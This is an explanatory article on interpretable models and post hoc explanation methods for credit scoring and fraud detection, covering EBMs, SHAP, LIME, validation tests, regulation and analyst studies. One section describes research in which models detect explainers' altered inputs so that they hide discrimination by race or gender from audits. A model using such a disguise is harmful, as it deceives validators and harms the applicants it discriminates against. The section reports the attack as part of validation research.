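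In a plain logistic regression, each feature pushes the log-odds in one direction at a constant rate. Fraud risk often does not follow this pattern. Criminals may test a stolen card with a tiny payment before making a large one, so the risk can be high for both the smallest and the largest payments.

Boosted trees can learn such patterns. XGBoost and LightGBM are two widely used versions. The training algorithm builds a small decision tree, then adds others one at a time, each correcting some of the remaining errors. The score is the sum of the outputs of hundreds of trees. Each tree can combine several features, so the bank has no table of coefficients to give a regulator, as *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) points out.

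A bank can make boosted trees more predictable with monotonic constraints, such as a rule that more debt never lowers the estimated risk, all else being equal. The algorithm then rejects any split that would break the rule. The lender never has to tell an applicant that they had too little debt, but the trees still combine features in ways that nobody can follow in full. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to ones with light constraints like these.

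An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is much closer to the transparent end. It replaces each weighted feature in the regression with a curve learned from the data, and it can include terms for pairs of features:

log-odds = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) describe the training process in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*. The algorithm fits a small tree to one feature, slightly corrects the predictions and moves on to the next feature. It repeats this for up to ten thousand iterations, then adds up each feature's trees to get that feature's curve. A validator can plot the curve for payment size and see whether the risk rises at both ends. When the bank retrains the model, the validator can lay the new curve over the old one to see what has changed.

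An EBM cannot update itself with each new payment, though. *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine* (Fazel, Bakhtiary and Bigdeli, 2026) suggests retraining it periodically on small batches instead.

Interpretable models can be large. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports tests on 24 real datasets in which EBMs stored 2,278 values on average in their curves and pair tables. The XGBoost models had 1,674 leaves, the end points of a tree's branches. More compact rule-based models needed 133 to 140 components. A reviewer can examine an EBM one curve at a time, which is impossible with boosted trees, but checking every value would still be slow.

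The pair terms are the hardest part of an EBM to interpret. Schwartz and colleagues trained one on loans from Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lender, and found that the term for income and loan size added risk for well-paid people with small loans, which they considered contrary to financial logic. But the term only corrects the separate curves for income and loan size, and both looked sensible. Adding nine pair terms improved the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by at most 0.4%, so a lender could reasonably leave them out. Schwartz and colleagues also cut the number of features from 87 to 10 without substantially reducing performance.

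### The dispute over accuracy

Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining complex models afterwards. An explanation that matched a complex model perfectly would be equivalent to it, making the original unnecessary. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it matches the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user may not know which.

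An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still be based on the wrong features. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again from their age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the American data she used, so a separate explanatory model could reproduce many of the predictions using race, which the original model never used. A lender could make the same mistake by attributing a refusal to an applicant's postcode when it was due to income. When something goes wrong, the lender also has to troubleshoot both the model and its explanation.

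Rudin also denies that interpretability generally reduces accuracy when the data are structured and the features have a clear meaning. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped the team much more than the choice of algorithm, because it revealed faults in the data and false assumptions. In her work, which included financial risk assessment, she had not come across a high-stakes problem that required a black box.

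The main argument for complex models is that they make fewer mistakes. Researchers often measure this with AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen fraud or defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen honest case or good borrower. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and one AUC point is 0.01. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 classifiers in 2015 and found consistent gains of three to five points for ensembles, which combine many models.

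Recent tests that include EBMs show much smaller gaps. The AUC figures in the table come from Schwartz and colleagues for Lending Club, Fazel and colleagues for card fraud, and *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* for the other two rows.

| Data | Logistic regression | EBM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 0.665 | 0.674 | 0.669 |
| Credit-card defaults | Not tested | 0.783 | 0.783 |
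| Card fraud | 0.981 | 0.984 | 0.980 |
| Average of 24 real datasets | Not tested | 0.908 | 0.908 |

The Lending Club test is closest to real use, because Schwartz and colleagues trained the models on loans up to July 2015 and tested them on later ones. But they did not try hard to optimise the models, so a well-tuned XGBoost might have done better. Compactness lowered scores slightly in the credit-card data, where the rule-based models scored between 0.771 and 0.779.

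The card-fraud result needs more care because only 492 of the 284,807 payments were fraudulent. In a further test, Fazel and colleagues gave all the models the 18 features that the EBM had ranked highest. The EBM again had a higher AUC than XGBoost, and its precision was higher (91.7% against 80.6%), but its recall was lower (76.3% against 82.2%). At these rates, the EBM would catch about 375 of the 492 frauds and raise 34 false alerts, while XGBoost would catch about 404 and raise 97. Many banks would accept 63 more false alerts to stop 29 more frauds. The EBM might produce similar results at a lower threshold, so a bank should compare the models at the thresholds it would use instead of relying on AUC.

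These data also do not meet Rudin's condition that the features be meaningful. To protect privacy, 28 of the 30 features are statistical mixtures of the original ones, with names such as V14. A fraud analyst can read the EBM's curve for V14 but can't learn anything about the payment from it.

The case for complexity is stronger for newer kinds of model. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 did best on average. Both are neural networks pretrained on a wide range of tables, many of them artificial. They read a lender's past loans together with the new applications and make predictions without retraining. Their advantage was largest where data were scarce or defaults were rare, as they might be when a bank launches a new kind of loan.

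The largest reported gains come from companies that train models on raw customer histories instead of tables of prepared features. The financial technology firm Revolut trained its PRAGMA models on 24 billion customer events. *PRAGMA* (2026) reports that the largest version improved fraud recall by 64.7% and precision by 16.7% over a model built for that task. These are relative changes, and Revolut withholds the absolute figures for commercial reasons. Since recall cannot exceed 100%, the older model must have caught less than 61% of frauds. If it caught 50%, PRAGMA would catch about 82%. *TREASURE* (2025) reports that Visa's payment model outperformed the company's existing system for detecting abnormal behaviour by 111%.

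Both companies assessed their own models, and a gain over an existing system does not show how well an EBM would do with good summaries of the same histories. Still, the evidence supports choosing different models for different tasks. A lender with an ordinary table of credit data seems to lose little or nothing by using an EBM. A bank whose fraud model could read long sequences of events might miss many more frauds if it used an interpretable model instead.

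### How SHAP divides up a score

A bank that chooses a complex model will probably consider SHAP first. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that SHAP and rankings of feature importance were the most widely used explanation methods in the British regulators' 2024 survey. SHAP is based on Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's score for one case and its average score.

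Suppose a payment comes from a new phone (feature A) and goes to a foreign shop (feature B). The score is 0.02 with no features known, 0.10 with A, 0.06 with B and 0.30 with both. The amount that each feature adds depends on which one the model learns first, so the method averages over both orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| B, then A | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.12 |

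The new phone contributes 0.16 and the foreign shop 0.12. Together they account for the whole difference of 0.28 between the starting score of 0.02 and the final score of 0.30. With n features, the Shapley value of feature j is

φⱼ = sum over S of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [f(S and j) − f(S)]

S ranges over every set of features that excludes j, |S| is the number of features in the set, and f is the model's score given only the features in brackets. The second bracket is the change in score when j is added to S. The first is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. With two features, each share is one half, as in the table.

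SHAP values do not show how the features work together. On its own, the new phone adds 0.08 and the foreign shop 0.04. The remaining 0.16 arises only when both are present, and SHAP splits it equally between them. An analyst who sees 0.16 for the phone and 0.12 for the shop cannot tell that more than half of the increase came from the combination. Rudin's objection that explanations must be wrong therefore applies to SHAP in that very different models can produce the same values, even though exactly calculated values add up to the model's real score.

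A model normally needs a value for every feature, so the software must fill in any it treats as unknown. It can use fixed baseline values, or draw values from a background sample of past cases and average the resulting scores. Filling in values becomes difficult when features are correlated. Schwartz and colleagues warn that SHAP may divide the credit between two closely related features, or give one a positive value and the other a negative one. They recommend checking correlations before trusting a ranking.

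SHAP values are also hard to calculate. Mestre and colleagues describe a fraud model with 87 features, which form more than 10²⁶ different sets. They estimate that Tree SHAP, which uses the structure of decision trees to avoid trying every set, would take less than 50 milliseconds per payment. Kernel SHAP works with any model but only approximates the values.

A validator can combine many local SHAP explanations into a global one by averaging the absolute value of each feature's contribution. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) does this for an XGBoost model with 79 features. Across 2,000 test transactions, the number of different senders paying into the receiving account ranked ninth. The sending account's number of connections contributed nothing, which makes sense because most sending accounts appeared only once in the data. Such a ranking helps a validator find useless features,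 but it does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the score.

### From contributions to reason codes

To turn contributions into reason codes, a lender first discards the features that helped the applicant. It then groups features that measure much the same thing, ranks the groups by contribution and describes the top ones in plain words.

Grouping features can change the main reason given for an applicant's risk score. Suppose low income adds 0.09 to the score, while three measures of recent borrowing add 0.05, 0.04 and 0.04. Income comes first if the lender ranks each feature separately, but recent borrowing comes first, with 0.13, if the lender groups those three measures.

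The baseline matters as much. In the payment example, the starting score of 0.02 was the average for all payments. If the bank instead compared the payment only with other foreign payments, the starting score would be 0.06 (assuming that new phones are equally common among foreign payments). The new phone would then contribute 0.24 and the foreign shop nothing. The first calculation explains why the payment looks riskier than a typical payment, and the second why it looks riskier than a typical foreign payment. Both are correct, but the first would give a customer two reasons and the second only one. American lenders face a similar choice when they select the comparison group for the reasons they must give under Regulation B.

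The bank should therefore record the baseline with each version of an adaptive model. If it refreshes the background sample every month, the reasons given for a decision can change even when the model has not. With an EBM, a lender can read the contributions from the model's curves instead of estimating them, but it still has to choose a baseline and decide which features belong together.

### LIME and counterfactual explanations

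LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, builds a simple model that imitates the complex one around a single case. It works in five steps:

1. Take the payment that needs explaining.
2. Create many slightly altered versions of it.
3. Have the complex model score each version.
4. Give more weight to the versions closest to the original.
5. Fit a simple model, such as a short linear regression, to the weighted scores and read off its coefficients.

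LIME's result depends on how far the altered cases can differ from the original. Suppose a fraud model gives a score of 0.05 to payments below £300 and 0.60 to those above, and a customer tries to pay £310. If the altered payments range from £301 to £319, they all score 0.60, and LIME's explanation gives the amount no weight. If they range from £250 to £370, the scores jump at £300. LIME fits a sloping straight line across that jump, so the amount appears to matter a great deal.

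A bank can apply the same idea to the whole model by training a decision tree to reproduce its outputs. This tree, called a global surrogate, gives a validator if-then rules to read. Rudin's criticism applies most directly to both kinds of surrogate, because they are separate models that can disagree with the original.

To produce a counterfactual explanation, the bank searches for the smallest change to an applicant's details that would move the score across the decision threshold. The bank has to define "smallest", since there is no natural way to compare £1,000 of income with a year of credit history. It should also exclude changes that the applicant cannot make, such as becoming younger.

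There may be several answers, and they depend on the threshold. Suppose the payment that scored 0.30 would have scored 0.05 from the customer's usual phone, or 0.09 at a British shop. If the bank blocks payments that score 0.25 or more, either change would have let the payment through. If the threshold is 0.07, only using the usual phone would have. The SHAP values are the same in both cases, because SHAP explains the score without using the threshold.

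Counterfactuals are easy for customers to understand, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest them for laypeople, for example to tell an applicant that 15% less debt would have secured a mortgage. But if the lender retrains its model before the applicant has paid off the debt, the advice may no longer hold. The lender should either warn the applicant of this or be prepared to honour the advice.

In fraud detection, an explanation that helps a customer can also help a thief. Mestre and colleagues give a sample explanation that a payment would have gone through if it had been below £120 and the merchant's country had matched the customer's registered location. A thief with the customer's card could use this information to get a payment approved. The bank could give the full explanation to its own analyst and tell the customer only that the amount and location were unusual.

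Mestre and colleagues propose combining the methods. The bank would calculate SHAP values for every payment, produce counterfactuals only for blocked payments that a customer disputes or an analyst reviews, and train a global surrogate each week for compliance staff. They estimate that 2% to 5% of blocked payments would need a counterfactual. This combination suits the different audiences and avoids running the slower calculations on most payments. However, the three explanations of the same model may conflict, and the bank must still establish whether each one is accurate, stable and useful.

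### Accepting less explanation in return for safeguards

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, in a paper for the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, do not expect anyone to explain the most complex models fully. Deep neural networks may have more parameters than data points, and even complete documentation might not help, because people can follow only about seven rules at once, according to research the paper cites. Vendors may also refuse to reveal how their models work. In the 2024 British survey, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. There is also no accepted standard for judging whether a post hoc explanation is correct.

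They also find it ironic that, under guidelines on model risk, a model that is hard to explain tends to receive a higher risk rating and therefore closer checks, including checks on how well the bank can explain it. A strict supervisor could in effect exclude such models.

The first change they consider would require developers to justify a model's complexity by showing how much better it performs than simpler challengers, including in scenarios with very different inputs. Their waiver for complex models that clearly outperform simpler ones would be more consequential. They would limit it to models that fall only slightly short of the standard for explanation, and would take into account the risks of how the model is used.

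In return, the bank would accept safeguards such as stability tests, human oversight and circuit breakers. These could also include third-party testing, closer monitoring and stronger controls on data. For uses that could seriously harm customers or the bank, it would have to be ready to stop using the model as soon as it found a flaw.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues do not say how large an improvement would justify a waiver. Judging by the benchmarks above, a lender could hardly argue for XGBoost on the Lending Club data, where an EBM did slightly better. A bank would have a strong case for a fraud model that raised recall from 50% to 82% if it could show that no interpretable model came close.

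They are more cautious about models that calculate regulatory capital, the financial cushion a bank must hold against losses. Some banks may use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default, and lower estimates generally mean less capital. Schwartz and colleagues cite research suggesting that machine learning could reduce capital requirements by 12.4% to 17%. A bank therefore has a financial interest in a model that underestimates defaults, and a supervisor who cannot follow the model may struggle to notice.

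As a compromise, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or combining them with a stricter output floor. Basel III, the international capital standard, already sets this floor at 72.5% of the capital that a standard method requires. If that method required €100 million and the bank's model only €60 million, the bank would have to hold €72.5 million, or €85 million with a floor of 85%. A floor protects depositors and taxpayers from an overoptimistic model, but it doesn't help borrowers whom the model wrongly rejects.

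### What practitioners believe supervisors allow

*Trade-offs in Financial AI* draws on 20 semi-structured interviews of 30 to 60 minutes, held between April and November 2025. The researchers began with their own contacts and then asked for referrals. Ten interviewees worked at commercial banks, five at AI vendors, and the rest at consultancies, development banks and an electronic money issuer. Most were in Europe. The researchers asked each interviewee to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and to justify the order. They used the rankings to start a discussion and did not analyse them statistically. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently, then agreed on common themes.

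The interviewees generally treated accuracy and compliance as conditions that any system had to meet. Ease of understanding determined whether colleagues would adopt a system, while cost and speed limited what was practical. Many of the interviewees described accuracy, compliance and ease of understanding as requirements to meet together, although the researchers call the relationship between them a trilemma, which usually implies that one of the three has to be compromised.

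Some interviewees described a conflict between explainability and accuracy. Two project managers said that the European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Banking Authority (EBA) do not let banks base decisions on black boxes such as neural networks and complicated boosted models. Both managers worked at the same bank, and the study included nobody from a supervisory authority. Their account is evidence of what one bank believed or had experienced, but there is good reason to doubt that a general ban exists.

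Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to calculate regulatory capital for credit risk, and that some authorities implicitly allow or explicitly recognise such uses. An EU bank needs its supervisor's permission to calculate this capital with its own model. According to Schwartz and colleagues, the EBA advises banks to avoid needlessly complex models where simpler ones give similar results, which suggests that complex models are not forbidden. They also cite EBA figures from November 2024 showing that 54% of European banks used AI for credit scoring and assessing creditworthiness. Outside lending, Mestre and colleagues describe a model that uses 250 boosted trees to block card payments automatically.

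This is enough to rule out a blanket ban, but it does not show how complex a model supervisors will accept. "Machine learning" covers simple decision trees as well as neural networks, and the brief mention of Intesa Sanpaolo does not specify the technique or the conditions of its use. The two project managers may be right that a deep neural network would have little chance of approval as a capital model. Banks may also avoid complex models without being told to. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* cites earlier research in which organisations worried that such models would lead to long and costly approval procedures.

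A ban on complex boosting would be hard to define. XGBoost and EBMs both learn through boosting, but XGBoost produces hundreds of trees that combine many features, while an EBM produces a set of curves that a validator can inspect. A bank seeking approval for an EBM should therefore name the algorithm and show the supervisor the finished curves.

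## Checking that explanations are accurate, stable and useful

SHAP, LIME and surrogate models describe a model from outside, so a bank that relies on them has to check their explanations separately. An explanation is accurate (researchers usually say "faithful") if it reflects what the model did. It is stable if trivial changes don't alter it, and useful if it helps someone do a job better. An explanation can have any one of these qualities without the others.

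A validator can test accuracy and stability on a copy of the model, away from customers:

| Test | Procedure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Replace the top-ranked features with ordinary values and score the case again | The score moves no more than when the validator replaces features at random |
| Repetition | Make a trivial change to the case, or use a new random seed, and explain it again | The reasons change but the score does not |
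| Comparison | Explain the same case with several methods | The methods give different top features, or opposite directions for the same feature |
| Planted cause | Build a model that decides on a feature of the validator's choosing, then explain it | The chosen feature is not at the top |

Usefulness is harder to test, because it takes people doing real work.

### Removing the top features

In the payment example, the model gave a score of 0.30 to a payment from a new phone to a foreign shop, and SHAP attributed 0.16 to the phone and 0.12 to the shop. If the validator substitutes the customer's usual phone, the score falls by 0.25, to 0.05. If the validator keeps the new phone but substitutes a British shop, the score falls by 0.21, to 0.09. Neither fall equals the SHAP value, because each feature matters more when the other is present. But SHAP ranked the two features in the right order,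 so the explanation passes. If SHAP had ranked the time of day first and changing the time had left the score at 0.30, the explanation would have failed.

Replacing features one at a time can mislead the validator. Suppose another model gives 0.30 to any payment with a new phone or a new delivery address, and this payment has both. Replacing only one leaves the score at 0.30, although together they account for all of it. The validator has to replace both at once to see their effect.

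Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, condense the removal test into one figure. They remove features from the top of the ranking downwards and record how uncertain the model becomes:

deletion score = 1 − average over k of [H(k) − H(0)] ÷ [H(d) − H(0)]

H(k) is the model's uncertainty after removing the top k features, and d is the number of features. A lower deletion score indicates a better ranking. With three features, a good ranking might produce 80% of the total rise in uncertainty after the first removal, 90% after the second and 100% after the third, for a score of 0.10. A poor ranking that produced 10%, 20% and 100% would score 0.57.

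The test's weakness is that it creates cases that never occur, such as a payment to a shop in Brazil through a card terminal in Leeds. The model was not trained on such payments, so its scores for them may reveal little about how it scores real ones. An older alternative is to retrain the model without the top features and see how much worse it performs. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that this requires access to the underlying model, which users of explanations often lack. A bank that buys its fraud score from a vendor would not have it. Retraining also tests something slightly different, because the new model may make up for the missing phone data by using location and perform as well as the original, even though the original relied on the phone data.

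### Repeating the explanation

Suppose the validator moves the same payment forward by one minute. The score stays at 0.30, but the phone's contribution drops from 0.16 to 0.10 and the shop's rises from 0.12 to 0.18. A customer would now hear a different main reason for the same decision. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measure this by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the score:

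sensitivity = distance between the two sets of contributions ÷ (change in score + δ)

The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences, here about 0.085, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. With δ at 0.01, the sensitivity is 8.5. The measure divides by the change in score because an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does. For example, if a payment crosses a £300 limit at which the score jumps, the explanation should give new reasons.

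Chance can also alter an explanation. LIME creates its altered cases at random, so its result depends on the random seed, the number that starts the program's random choices. The validator can run LIME 20 times with different seeds and record how far each feature moves from its usual rank. *Shapley in Context* (2026) uses such a measure for Shapley values calculated from repeated calls to a language model, and accepts some movement in rank where contributions are nearly equal. That is reasonable in research, but if a lender reports the top four reasons, a swap between fourth and fifth place changes what the applicant is told.

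Explanations can vary widely in stability. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) ranked features by SHAP on 30 random subsamples of 200 transactions each. It compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 if they are all identical and 0 if there is no agreement among them. W was 0.99 for XGBoost and 0.50 for an LSTM, a neural network that reads sequences. The study used a different version of SHAP for each, so the LSTM's lower score may not be due entirely to the model. The study treats values above 0.7 as suitable for regulatory documentation, but that cut-off is its own, and the American guidance doesn't set one.

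A third model in the study, a network that analyses links between transactions, had a perfect W of 1.00. But SHAP ranked 64 internal quantities that the network had computed, rather than the 431 original features it ranked for the other two models. Such rankings can be perfectly consistent without helping an analyst understand the payment. The network's explanations also did worse on faithfulness.

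For an adaptive model, the validator should also retrain it on the same data with a new random seed and compare the reasons for its decisions. Lin and Wang (2025) note in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* that researchers have paid little attention to whether SHAP values are stable between model runs. If two versions are equally accurate but refuse the same applicant for different reasons, those reasons depend partly on the seed.

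### Comparing methods

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms, then measured how much explanation methods disagree. Of the 25, 22 said they almost always used several methods to explain one prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. The data scientists cared about which features ranked highest, their order and the direction of their effects. Hardly any compared the contribution values, because LIME and SHAP use different scales.

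Suppose SHAP and LIME give these top three reasons for a fraud score:

| Rank | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | New phone, raises risk | New phone, raises risk |
| 2 | Foreign shop, raises risk | Amount, lowers risk |
| 3 | Amount, raises risk | Age of account, raises risk |

The lists share two of their three features, so feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, and sign agreement counts only shared features with the same direction. Both are 1/3, because only the phone meets each condition.

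Krishna and colleagues applied six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on public data. One dataset, COMPAS, covers American criminal defendants and has seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. The methods disagreed more on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, which has 20 features, and they tended to disagree at least as much for neural networks as for logistic regression.

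They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either applied an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. When SHAP was an option, participants chose it in about two thirds of the disagreements.

Explanation methods can also disagree in working fraud systems. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) used LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter (a method for tree-based models) to explain the scores of an online retailer's live fraud model. Each method listed six features per payment. SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their features, LIME and SHAP 41%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter only 23.5%.

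Disagreement does not prove that any of the methods is wrong, because they may measure different things, as SHAP does with two different baselines. Agreement is not proof of accuracy either, since methods that work in similar ways can miss the same things. A developer can also produce agreement on purpose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that the methods agree more. The comparison is best used to choose cases for further investigation, starting with the removal test.

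### Planting a cause, and hiding one

A validator can plant a known cause by training a model on a copy of the card data in which every payment to one type of shop is labelled as fraud. The type of shop should then rank first in the explanation. The validator can also add a column of random numbers, which should rank near the bottom.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, ran a version of this test and then defeated it. They built models that decided solely on race or gender. LIME and SHAP both exposed the plain versions, with the sensitive feature at the top. The researchers then disguised the models by exploiting the way both methods alter a case and watch the score:

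1. Alter many real records as LIME or SHAP would.
2. Train a separate classifier to tell the altered records from the real ones.
3. If a record looks real, decide by race or gender.
4. If it looks altered, decide by a harmless feature.

The model therefore still discriminated against real people, while the explanations came from records on which it did not discriminate. In one COMPAS example, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to zero, and a meaningless feature received a coefficient of 0.42.

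The table shows the share of held-out cases in which a single harmless feature displaced the sensitive one from first place. "Communities" is a dataset about crime in American communities.

| Data | Sensitive feature | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% |
| German loans | Gender | 91% | 85% |

SHAP was somewhat harder to deceive. When the disguise used two harmless features, it succeeded in 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of Communities cases. The models built to deceive LIME reproduced every discriminatory decision, but those built to deceive SHAP matched the original model on only 75% to 91% of held-out cases, because the classifier mislabeled some real records as altered.

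The attack requires a developer who intends to cheat, and it targeted the general-purpose version of SHAP, which probes a model from outside. A validator with access to the code might well notice a second model hidden inside the first. An outside examiner who can only submit cases and read the scores has less protection, and researchers are still working on defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025). The examiner can more simply ignore the explanations and compare the decisions on real men and women, since a count of approvals would show if a lender approves only men.

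### Explanations and fairness in credit models

Honest lenders may know that a model treats groups differently and want an explanation to show them how to correct it. FinRegLab, an American non-profit research centre, and researchers at Stanford tested whether explanations can do this. For *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), they gave the same credit models to seven companies that sell explanation tools, and also ran open-source tools on them. The models ranged from logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of features, and were trained on a representative sample of American credit records from 2009 to 2017.

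The tools had to help with three legal or supervisory tasks: giving refused applicants their reasons, looking for discrimination, and managing model risk as economic conditions changed. For each task, some tools found relevant information about the model's behaviour, but no tool did best at all three, and results depended on users' choices. A lender therefore can't assume that a tool that is good at finding the reasons for a refusal will also be good at finding discrimination.

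Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) had reported the fairness results in a short paper under the same title. One of their measures was the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's. If a lender approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.75. American lenders are expected to look for less discriminatory models, and the companies proposed ways to find them.

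Two of the proposals were to drop the features that the tools had identified as the main drivers of the disparity. This did not significantly improve fairness, and it made the models considerably worse at predicting default, probably because credit features overlap. A model without one measure of debt can recover much the same information from several others, but it loses whatever the dropped feature alone had contributed.

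Automated searches worked better. One trained models both to predict well and to reduce the gap between groups, varying the weight on each goal to give the lender a range of models to choose from. These methods still worked well on a new set of applicants with a different composition, although the best one depended on the type of model and the measure of fairness. Complex models generally predicted better and had smaller gaps between groups than simple ones, which counts against the assumption that making a model easier to understand makes it fairer.

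There is also a theoretical argument for this. In *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), Blattner, Nelson and Spiess consider a regulator who can see only a simplified description of a lender's complex model. They find that forcing the lender to use a fully transparent model is wasteful if the best model is complex and the lender's interests do not differ too much from the regulator's. They also find that the regulator is usually better served by a description that focuses on where those interests conflict, such as racial disparities, than by one designed to fit the model's average behaviour.

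Suppose a surrogate tree reproduces 97% of a lender's decisions, and all its errors concern a minority that makes up 5% of applicants. The tree then gets the lender's decision wrong for three fifths of that group. An auditor who checked only the 97% figure would approve the tree without noticing that its errors all concern the people the audit was meant to protect.

### What happened when fraud analysts used explanations

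None of these tests shows whether an explanation helps the person who reads it. Jesus and colleagues were among the first to test this with working fraud analysts, real payments and a deployed model. Three experienced analysts reviewed 1,300 payments made to an online retailer in November 2019. The model was unsure about all of them, and half were fraudulent.

The analysts first saw only the data on each payment. In the next stage they also saw the model's score, and in the last stage an explanation listing six features was added.

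| Information shown | Payments | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 seconds |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 seconds |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 seconds |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 seconds |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 seconds |

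The score made the analysts 25% faster but cut their accuracy by 11 points, to about that of a coin toss. Explanations seemed to restore much of the lost accuracy. A bank could easily have concluded that analysts who see a score should also see SHAP values.

The figures do not support so firm a conclusion. The gains from adding explanations to the score, between 5.5 and 8.7 points, were not statistically significant. Jesus and colleagues chose their sample size to detect differences of 15 points, so they could easily have missed a real gain this small or seen one by chance. They also used a 10% significance level rather than the stricter, more usual 5%, and the drop in accuracy caused by the score was significant only at the 10% level (p = 0.08). The analysts went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice may account for some of the recovery.

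The analysts liked LIME least, probably because its explanations kept repeating the same reasons. One feature appeared in 89.7% of them, and LIME used only 34 of the 111 available features. Explanations that hardly vary can score well on stability but give an analyst nothing new to consider.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment under conditions closer to real work. The same three analysts reviewed 500 payments in each of seven conditions, 3,500 in total. About 15% of the payments were fraudulent, roughly the same share as in the invented bank's alerts in the card example. The researchers judged the decisions by the money lost instead of by accuracy. This time explanations slowed the analysts down and brought no measurable gain.

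The change of measure matters because accuracy counts a missed fraud of £20 the same as one of £900, and it depends heavily on the mix of cases. If the analysts in the first experiment had kept the same recall and false positive rate on a set of cases with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 77% with data only, 72% with the score, 79% with SHAP and 80% with LIME. LIME would have overtaken the data-only condition without anyone making a better decision. As in the card example, approving every payment unread would have scored highest, at 85%.

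This calculation also shows that the lower fraud rate cannot by itself explain why the apparent benefit disappeared, because each kind of explanation would still have beaten the score alone by about six to eight points. The costs of the errors and the larger samples probably mattered more. The original evidence of a benefit was also weaker than the second paper implies. That paper calls the gain from explanations significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not.

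The second experiment deserves more weight because its conditions were more realistic and it had more cases. The version published in 2024 argues that flawed designs have generally led researchers to overestimate how useful explanations are. Still, three analysts are very few, and both experiments are compatible with a modest benefit for some analysts or with a modest harm. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* later replaced the analysts with simulated users and again found that no explanation method did better than giving no explanation. However, a simulation is a weak test of how people respond to advice.

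### More confidence, no better decisions

The largest recent test supports the more sceptical reading. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people in 2026. The cases came from five datasets, including real card payments, loans and maternal health. The researchers compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in the features treated as unknown. All explanations appeared in the same format, with the four largest contributions and short reason codes, and everyone also reviewed some cases without an explanation.

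No version reliably improved accuracy or saved time on the slowest cases, but three clearly raised people's confidence. For the one with the largest effect, the odds of reporting a higher level of confidence were 1.58 times those without an explanation, enough to raise an even chance of reporting high confidence to 61%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. In a bank, this bias could lead an analyst to accept the model's mistakes with more confidence.

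They also checked whether the technical tests predicted what people found helpful, and the tests generally did not. The version with the best deletion score filled in zeros for unknown features, and reviewers found it confusing. Reviewers also disliked the version that concentrated its contributions on the fewest features, although designers often assume that short explanations are easier to follow. A validator still needs the removal and repetition tests to check whether an explanation is accurate, but passing them doesn't show that the explanation will help an analyst.

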